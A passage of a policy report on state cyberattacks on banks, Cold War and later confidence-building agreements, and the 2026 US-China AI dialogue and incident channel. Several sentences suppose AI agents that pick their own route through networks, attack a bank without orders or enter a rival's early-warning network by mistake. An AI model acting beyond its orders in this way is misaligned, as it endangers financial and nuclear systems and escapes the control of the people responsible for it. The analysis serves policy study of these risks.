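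G20 finance ministers also took up the subject at their March 2017 meeting in Baden-Baden, but promised much less. Their communiqué warned that malicious use of information technology could "endanger financial stability". They promised to make their own financial institutions more resilient, including against threats from outside the G20, and asked the FSB to take stock of existing rules. They did not promise to refrain from attacking banks. The supervisors' work of 2026 follows the same approach of strengthening possible victims without restraining possible attackers.

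### What states have done

The record contains attacks on banks both before and after 2017, and most of them fall into a few kinds of relationship.

| Target and date | Who others blame | What happened | Relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | North Korea | Forged payment orders and concealed records | Theft by a state under sanctions |
| Ukrainian companies and banks, June 2017 | Russia | Destructive malware, which spread worldwide | Armed conflict |
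| Two large Ukrainian banks, February 2022 | Russia | Overloaded websites and apps | Days before a full invasion |
| Bank Sepah in Iran, June 2025 | A group widely linked to Israel | Halted services; the group claimed to have destroyed data | War |

The theft from Bangladesh's central bank came closest to the conduct Maurer and colleagues wanted to ban. The hackers sent orders over SWIFT, the network banks use for payment messages, asking the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer about $951 million. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines. Malware inside Bangladesh Bank altered its records to hide the transfers. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer. North Korea has since turned heavily to stealing cryptocurrency, and the FBI blamed it for taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

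The NotPetya malware struck Ukraine in June 2017, three months after ministers from the G20, which includes Russia, met in Baden-Baden. It spread through a Ukrainian accounting program and damaged companies around the world. The White House put the total cost at about $10 billion. Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, was among the companies that reported attacks on the day the malware struck.

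The 2022 attack was milder. Customers of PrivatBank and Oschadbank could not use online services for some hours, and some received false text messages saying cash machines were out of order. Whoever sent the messages seems to have wanted to cause a bank run. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence within three days, far faster than in the Olympic case, although there were few other plausible suspects with an invasion imminent. Sources in Ukrainian military intelligence later claimed to have disrupted Russian banks in turn.

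During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that has served Iran's armed forces. Customers reported that they could not access their accounts. A day later the group took about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and sent it to addresses from which nobody could recover it, so money was evidently not the motive. Israel has not acknowledged any role.

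Goldberg (2026) reports in *Iran Cyber Risk* that the war between the United States and Iran put American banks on high alert in early March 2026. The attack she links to those tensions hit Stryker, a medical device maker, and a pro-Iranian group claimed it as retaliation. The alert is not evidence that any bank was attacked, but American prosecutors have previously charged seven Iranians with overloading the websites of dozens of American financial firms between 2011 and 2013.

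None of these cases involved a state secretly falsifying balances at a major bank to destroy trust in it, which gives the norm some support. But very few states may have had both the ability and a motive to do so, and such an attack might succeed because nobody noticed it.

### Does mutual dependence protect banks?

Cooperation seems easier in finance than in nuclear command because an attacker would share the damage. A state that would gain 20 from attacking a rival's banks, but lose 30 when the disruption reached its own economy, is better off holding back. The other rows of the table change only the state's circumstances, and all the numbers are illustrative.

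| Attacker | Gain from attack | Damage to itself | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected to the system, at peace | 20 | 30 | Hold back |
| Connected to the system, at war | 60 | 30 | Attack |
| Cut off by sanctions | 20 | 2 | Attack |
| Connected, but the target is isolated | 20 | 2 | Attack |

The first row fits the United States and China in peacetime. Their financial systems are so closely connected that trouble at a Chinese bank can spread to American markets, as an incident in November 2023 showed. Criminals using LockBit ransomware disabled the New York brokerage of China's largest bank, ICBC. The brokerage could not settle trades in US government bonds and briefly owed another bank about $9 billion, and its parent bank in Beijing had to put in money.

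Russia's behaviour in 2022 also offers some support. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut several of its banks off from SWIFT, but the Russian state is not publicly known to have responded with a destructive attack on a major Western bank. Fear of harming itself may explain this, but so might fear of retaliation, good defences at Western banks, or its hackers being busy in Ukraine.

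Dependence on a shared financial system protects it much less in a war. An attacker has more to gain, and sanctions may already have cut the links through which the damage would have spread to its own economy. China has had its own system for international payments in renminbi since 2015, and the sanctions on Russia give it a reason to expand its use. If this makes China less exposed to sanctions, it will also have less reason to protect the system that Americans rely on.

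Sanctions also leave the sanctioned state less protected from attack. American sanctions had left Bank Sepah with few links to foreign banks, so whoever attacked it had little reason to fear that the damage would spread. A promise that protected only banks with many foreign links would exclude those in the greatest danger.

States that steal for revenue have a different interest. North Korea needs the financial system to keep working, since stolen money is useless if nobody accepts it. It may not want to cause a general collapse, but it gains directly from forging the records of individual banks. Keeping Maurer and colleagues' promise would mean giving up that income, and a shared fear of crisis gives North Korea little reason to do so.

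Even a careful state may misjudge how far an attack will spread. NotPetya's makers apparently did, and AI agents that choose their own route through a network make such mistakes more likely. This risk should make connected states more cautious, but it has no such effect on criminal groups or on an AI agent that attacks a bank without orders.

### China's seat at the Financial Stability Board

Chinese financial officials already meet their American and European counterparts at the FSB, which gives finance an advantage that nuclear command lacks. The FSB (2026) brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and reaches about 70 more through regional groups. China's members take part in assessing risks and writing standards. *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*, in National Technology News, reports that in May 2026 Bailey asked Anthropic to brief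 the FSB's members, who include Chinese officials, on Mythos Preview. Few foreigners could use the model at the time.

Membership gives China a say in guidance that its banks may later follow, and gives all members contacts who understand payments. Supervisors can also do some useful work together without much trust. They could agree on what counts as a serious incident, compare how quickly banks recover, or rehearse the failure of a supplier that both countries use, though they would have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

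The FSB has no power to compel any of this and relies on national regulators to act, as The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* notes. China's membership of the FSB does not entitle its banks to use American models, and membership did not protect European members from the June order. Aldasoro and colleagues expect geopolitics to limit the sharing of threat intelligence, which is what a bank most needs during an attack. The G7 promised in May to share more information on these risks, but China is not a member.

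The officials who meet at the Financial Stability Board (FSB) also have no command over their governments' hackers. The People's Bank of China could sincerely assure the Federal Reserve that it wants American payment systems to keep running, yet not know what China's military or intelligence services had planned. The same is true in reverse. A promise of restraint would have to come from the leaders who control those services. North Korea and Iran, the states with the least to lose from a financial crisis, are not members of the FSB.

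## The record of earlier agreements between rivals

Nuclear-armed rivals have made agreements about accidents, warnings and interference since 1963. They have kept some through decades of hostility and broken others within months. Several deal with situations in which something alarming happens and one government has to convince another that it meant no harm. An AI-enabled intrusion would create the same problem, although nobody drafted these agreements with AI in mind.

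### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted, as Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*. The two governments had discussed a direct link before the crisis without agreeing on one. In June 1963 they signed an agreement to install one, and it opened on 30 August. It carried typed text, because a telephone might have led to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations.

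Neither leader had to use the hotline. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the first substantive message came almost four years later, on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides and exchanged 20 messages in six days. These are the only hotline messages from the Cold War that researchers can easily read. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) found that the messages had mixed effects.

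On 6 June, President Lyndon Johnson complained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Soviet media were accusing the United States of taking part in the fighting. He added, "you know where our carriers are." The Soviet government checked with its ships' crews in the Mediterranean, who confirmed Johnson's account, and Soviet media dropped the accusation. Two days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

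The Soviet navy could check what President Johnson said about US carriers. If a government denied hacking a rival's command network, the rival would have no similar way to check the denial, and therefore little reason to believe it.

The hotline was less helpful at other times that summer. Neither side used it as the crisis grew in the three weeks before the war. On 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Moscow had told a KGB officer to find out informally how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but he met his American contact too late to affect events. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, because leaders can exchange messages faster than their officials can gather information.

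Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. Some messages were meant to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he used the hotline in 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow over the war between India and Pakistan. Even so, both governments have kept it working since 1963 and modernised it several times. Miller calls it an insurance policy, though he cites a 1991 analysis that found it would probably not survive a nuclear exchange.

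### Reporting accidents and interference

The Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971, went further by creating duties. Each side had to:

- guard its own nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use
- notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation
- notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with those systems or their communications
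- announce in advance any missile launch beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The agreement has no end date, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It does not define interference, so the duty to report it seems to cover hacking as well as jamming. The United States and Russia may therefore already have to tell each other about some intrusions into nuclear command. China has no equivalent agreement with the United States.

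However, the duty to report interference applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that discovers the event makes that judgement. Reporting it would also mean admitting that someone had got into its warning system. Neither side is publicly known to have reported interference under the agreement.

In November 1979, a training tape set off a false alarm of an attack in the American warning system, and American aircraft took off. Soviet leaders heard reports of the incident. Four days after the alarm, Leonid Brezhnev complained through his ambassador. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes his message as a warning about the "extreme danger" of such errors. American officials had recognised the mistake within minutes, so they could argue that there had been no risk of war and therefore nothing to report.

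American officials suspected Brezhnev's motives. A State Department telegram to the U.S. Mission to NATO warned that Moscow might use the American false alert to obstruct the planned deployment of new nuclear weapons in Europe. One official disagreed and asked, in a note published by the National Security Archive, whether Washington would not worry about a similar false alert on the Soviet side. A government that reports a failure of its warning AI could expect the same suspicion from its rival, and might fear that the rival would exploit the failure politically.

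The two countries have a much better record of announcing missile launches. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital that exchange notifications around the clock. A 1988 agreement extended the duty of notice to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles and required each notice to give the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. In November 2024 it notified the United States shortly before firing a new type of missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia gave up little by sending the notice, which made the United States less likely to misread the launch.

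Accidents are harder to announce because nobody plans them. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had military hotlines, but Pakistan complained that India had not informed it of the accident. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it might have if the missile had landed during one of the countries' frequent crises.

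### Ships, satellites and nuclear sites

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other, and ships sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal what they were about to do, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss incidents. By American counts, dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s.

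This agreement was easier to keep than a cyber agreement would be. A captain could see who was breaking the rules and photograph the violation, sailors on both sides were at risk in a collision, and neither navy had to give up any ships. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) recommends a similar approach for China and the United States, with informal limits on dangerous actions rather than on weapons. But the naval agreement did not regulate the movements of submerged submarines, which, like most cyber operations, are useful because they are hidden.

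The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, treat it as a precedent for regular talks on AI. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks have lasted, but with interruptions. Chinese officers failed to appear for a meeting in December 2020, and Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024. This suggests that regular talks can rebuild contact after a crisis but may not be available during one.

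In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", mainly the satellites they used to check compliance with arms treaties. Later treaties repeated the promise. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up obstructed an extension.

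No American or Soviet attack on the other's verification satellites has become public. In 1975 intense infrared light from Soviet territory reached American satellites, and press reports suggested that the Soviet Union was blinding them with lasers. American analysts concluded that the light came from fires along broken gas pipelines.

The satellite ban protected a function, so neither side had to list its secret satellites. A pledge to stay out of nuclear command would face the problem of listing secret systems. The ban was also mutual, since a state that blinded its rival's satellites risked losing its own. The American think tank CNAS (2021) adds that the two sides appear to have shown some unwritten restraint on anti-satellite weapons. However, a satellite's owner will usually notice if it stops sending pictures, but may not notice an intruder who copies data and leaves the satellite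 working.

India and Pakistan, by contrast, exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January from 1992 to at least 2025, under a 1988 agreement not to attack those sites. Each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. The practice survived the 1999 Kargil war, which shows that bitter rivals can identify protected sites to each other. But reactors cannot move and are visible to satellites, so listing them reveals much less than listing command networks would.

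### Promises about cyber operations

In June 2013 the United States and Russia set up three links for cyber incidents. One connected their computer emergency teams, one used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and one was a secure phone line between senior White House and Kremlin officials. A joint working group on cyber security stopped meeting after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, the Obama administration sent a warning about Russian cyber interference through the risk reduction centres. By then Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails, which had been published. Because the message was a complaint, it does not show whether Moscow would believe an explanation of an accident.

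The most closely tracked cyber agreement is the one Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, so it would not have prohibited the theft of records on some 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had blamed on China that year. In April 2015, Obama had created new powers to sanction hackers, and before Xi's visit US officials were considering using them against Chinese companies.

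In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it. China was also reorganising its military and fighting corruption in its ranks, and the United States had indicted five Chinese officers.

Some of the decline may also reflect better concealment, as work moved from the military to more careful hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Suppose investigators found half of all intrusions before the change and a quarter afterwards. If the number they found fell by 90%, from 100 to 10, the true number fell by 80%, from 200 to 40.

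The theft later resumed. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was breaking the agreement, and the next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from American goodwill. China has denied stealing trade secrets. The promise may have reduced theft for a year or two, but it did not hold once relations between the two countries worsened.

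The broadest promises came from the United Nations. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyber operations. One was that states should not violate their obligations under international law by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure or impairing its services to the public. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

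The norm also does not clearly prohibit gaining access to infrastructure without yet damaging it, which is the conduct that would worry a nuclear commander most. American officials say that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, have gained such access to power, water and transport networks in the United States so that they can disrupt them in a war. China denies this. The norm may also not cover an AI agent that causes damage without orders, because it refers to intentional damage.

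In July 2025 UN members agreed by consensus to replace a series of temporary working groups on cyber security with a permanent Global Mechanism, which took over in 2026. It has yearly plenary meetings, two specialised groups and a review conference every five years. It takes decisions by consensus and cannot punish anyone. The temporary groups had discussed how AI could create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. They also created a directory of official contacts for cyber incidents, which more than 100 states have joined. The directory could help a government find the right person to call.

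The UN discusses military AI separately. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and increase the risk of miscalculation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He also said weapons should remain under human control.

### The unanswered line to Beijing

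The United States and China agreed on a secure line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. The defence line helped in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that Donald Trump would not provoke a crisis before the election. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes many more failures. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador.

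The best-known failure came in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. According to RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication*, Chinese officials at first did not answer American questions and then gave information slowly, apparently because Beijing did not think the balloon was serious. After an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined to speak to him. China's defence ministry later said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation (Fortune, 2023).

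Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, and McFarland trace much of this silence to how China makes decisions. Information mostly flows down from the leadership, and officials below the top have little authority to act. An official who spoke directly to a foreign government could also face accusations of foreign influence. Officials therefore wait while the top leaders consult others in the party and state and choose a response, which can take days.

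Freeman and McFarland also describe political reasons for the silence. Many Chinese officials think hotlines encourage American risk-taking near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot be as open as the United States.

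Slow decision-making explains the 12-hour wait in 2001 better than the refusal in 2023, for which Beijing gave a political reason. It also doesn't explain why the line worked in 2020, when China had the same political system. One difference is that in 2020 Beijing feared an attack and wanted reassurance, while in 2023 it had something to explain. Two cases are too few to be sure that this difference matters, but if it does, Beijing might welcome a call about an American AI agent that had entered one of its networks, but leave Washington waiting for an explanation of a Chinese one.

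A different kind of line might get quicker answers. Freeman and McFarland relay a suggestion by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only link that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese official could then confirm receipt before the leadership decided how to respond. Unofficial contacts could help too. In 2020 the Pentagon learned of China's fears partly through track-two dialogues.

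### What the record can teach about AI

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the Cold War measures with the AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. She classes the new arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance of power, and include no verification or enforcement. She thinks Cold War experience can help judge their prospects, but that today's geopolitics and the nature of AI bring new difficulties and opportunities.

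| Promise | Could the other side see a violation? | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report interference with warning systems (1971) | Rarely | No publicly known report |
| Announce missile launches (1971, 1988) | Yes, with satellites and radar | Mostly kept |
| Avoid dangerous behaviour at sea (1972) | Yes | Fewer incidents |
| Leave verification satellites alone (1972–2026) | Usually | No publicly known attack |
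| Do not attack listed nuclear sites (India and Pakistan, 1988) | Yes | Kept |
| Do not steal trade secrets (2015) | Sometimes | Theft fell, then returned |
| Do not damage critical infrastructure (UN, 2015) | Damage is visible, but blame takes time | Broken repeatedly |

Rivals have mostly kept promises when each could see for itself whether the other was complying. Such promises resemble Coe and Vaynman's closed deals, which need no inspectors. They are also easy to keep, since a state that promises to announce its missile tests can still carry them out. Rivals have kept promises about cyber operations less often, partly because violations are harder to see and trace.

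A military knows when it is about to test a missile, but it may not know what its own AI agents have done, a difficulty that the Cold War agreements seldom faced. China also has less research on those agreements to draw on, since Chinese scholars have studied how Cold War trust-building worked in practice much less than the Cold War in general (Yu 2022, *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building*). Yu also points out that the American and Chinese economies depend on each other far more than the American and Soviet ones did, which may give the two governments another reason to avoid a crisis.

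States largely kept all four promises in the table whose violations were fairly easy to see, but four is a very small sample. If states had an even chance of keeping each promise, they would still keep all four one time in 16. The four cases are not independent, since three involved the same two countries during the Cold War. The public record may also be incomplete. Washington and Moscow updated their hotline arrangements in a 1976 protocol that may have stayed entirely secret for years, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

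Governments also choose what to negotiate about, and usually start with what is easiest. In December 1962 the United States proposed a hotline as one of several measures that offered "opportunities for early agreement", according to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The naval agreement did not cover submerged submarines, nor did the 2015 promise cover ordinary spying. A pledge to stay out of a rival's nuclear command would restrict the kind of secret activity that negotiators have usually avoided, so its chances are probably worse than the success of earlier agreements suggests.

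## What governments have agreed, and what the texts leave out

Governments have found it easiest to agree that people, not AI systems, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France jointly promised this in 2022, the American and Chinese presidents endorsed it in 2024, and the UN General Assembly urged all nuclear-armed states to adopt it in 2025. No government promises in these texts to keep its hackers out of another state's nuclear command systems. A few texts contain soft commitments to testable or explainable military AI, but China and Russia have not signed them.

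### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met for government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a senior diplomat from China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The two governments issued no joint statement. The White House called the talks "candid and constructive" and said its officials had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

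Six months later, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their own accounts of the meeting. The two leaders also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data, wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends retaliation. A president with six minutes to decide approves the recommendation. This would not break the commitment, because a person made the decision.

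The United States had already gone further on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers the warning centre. A month after Lima, Congress wrote a related principle into the annual defence act, requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

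### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the AI talks one of the meeting's three "most important achievements", according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

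The White House said the two countries should build a relationship of "strategic stability". The document does not apply the phrase to either country's nuclear forces, though nuclear specialists might take it as a reference to first strikes and arms races.

Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He said the United States could hold them because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Neither man publicly proposed limits on the two governments' own hacking.

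Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. On 20 September he and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade, and the teams also talked about AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it the countries' first AI dialogue, although that description better fits the earlier Geneva meeting.

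Economic officials can usefully discuss how to keep an AI model away from criminals. But they have no authority over nuclear forces or military hackers, so they could not negotiate a pledge to stay out of nuclear command systems without involving other parts of their governments.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and each government published its own version of what the presidents had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

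| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text does not use it, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless while both sides know what Trump means. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing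 incident could argue that an ordinary hacking agent was not superintelligence.

The two governments agreed to "exchange views" and to "establish" a channel, but they did not promise to report any particular event. Washington and Moscow made such a promise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of interference with their warning systems. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the presidents finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

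The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These communications could matter more than the AI channel for nuclear command, because they would connect the people who would have to respond to a suspicious intrusion.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

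In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

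The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day. In a television interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the understanding in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

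The first version covers far more than the other two. Read literally, it would ban the automatic guns that have defended American warships against missiles for decades. The second and third depend on what counts as "major". A spy agency would probably not consider copying files from an early-warning network a major military operation, but the country that discovered the intrusion might consider it one.

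"Involved" is also a weak word, because a person who approves a cyber operation at the start is involved in it even if an AI agent then chooses which networks to enter. People started all the tests in which AI models broke into real companies during 2026, so a rule about who launches an operation would not have prevented those intrusions.

The understanding Bessent described would still go further than Lima if Beijing confirmed it, because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found that no written statement released after the talks included it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Without a text, Chinese officials could later reasonably say they had agreed only to the general principle in their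 own account.

### The November exchange and the incident channel

As of 5 December, the two governments were not publicly known to have held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have been meant to count as one, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The American deadline, "by November", would also allow for an earlier session, but the Chinese wording would not.

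Neither government was publicly known to have opened the incident channel or sent a message over it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In September, Berkowitz had also found it unclear which incidents would qualify. The two governments may have settled these questions privately, as Washington and Moscow apparently did with some of their hotline arrangements. Trump and Xi have another chance to announce progress at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

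According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models causes a serious incident. The table applies that description to four hypothetical events.

| Event | Does it fit the description? | Why a warning might not come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI agent enters a rival's network by mistake during a test | Yes | The testers may not notice for months |
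| A spy agency uses an AI model to enter a rival's early-warning network | Possibly | The agency would expose its own operation |
| Criminals use a downloadable Chinese model to attack American banks | Possibly | The developer cannot see what users do with it |
| An AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening | Possibly | The owner would reveal a weakness |

The channel could be most useful for the first event, because the owner has every reason to explain. The second event is the most dangerous for nuclear command and the one a government is least likely to report. A wider definition of "incident" would not help much with the second event, since the intrusion would be deliberate.

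### Agreements among many states

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The first version included a clause on human control over decisions on nuclear use, but the version that states began endorsing that November left it out. The change may have made it easier for countries that reject nuclear weapons altogether to join, but it also removed the only part of the declaration that dealt with such weapons.

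More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, including Britain and France. China, Russia, India and Pakistan have not. Its signatories say that states should:

- test military AI rigorously, within well-defined uses and throughout its life
- build it with methods and data that their own defence staff can audit
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

These measures would make AI more predictable, but the declaration is not legally binding and each state judges its own compliance. A state's rivals would therefore have to trust its own account of whether it complies.

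The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. Support for the summits' texts has changed as the texts have become more specific.

| Summit | Support | Among those that stayed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | India |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, India |
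| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States, China |

The organisers did not invite Russia to the first two summits because of its invasion of Ukraine. The text from The Hague was a general call for responsible use. The Seoul text restored the clause on nuclear weapons that the United States had dropped from its own declaration, and China did not sign it. The Seoul text also included one of the clearest official statements on explainability, which was that the people who use military AI should be able to understand, explain and trace its outputs.

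In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared that their adversaries would restrict themselves less. The fall to 35 supporters fits his explanation, but it also followed a change of government in Washington, so the text's content was probably not the only cause.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. A year later it adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which urges nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and to publish policies that say so. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained.

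Three of those opponents had already promised human control over nuclear decisions, so they evidently did not object to the principle. Their votes suggest that they did not want the General Assembly to set the terms. The resolution is not binding, and most of the states whose behaviour it addresses did not support it.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had another opportunity in May 2026, at the conference that reviews the treaty roughly every five years, but the conference ended without consensus, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Agreement would have mattered because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to the treaty. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea says it has left, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states would have been outside it.

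### Positions of the other nuclear-armed states

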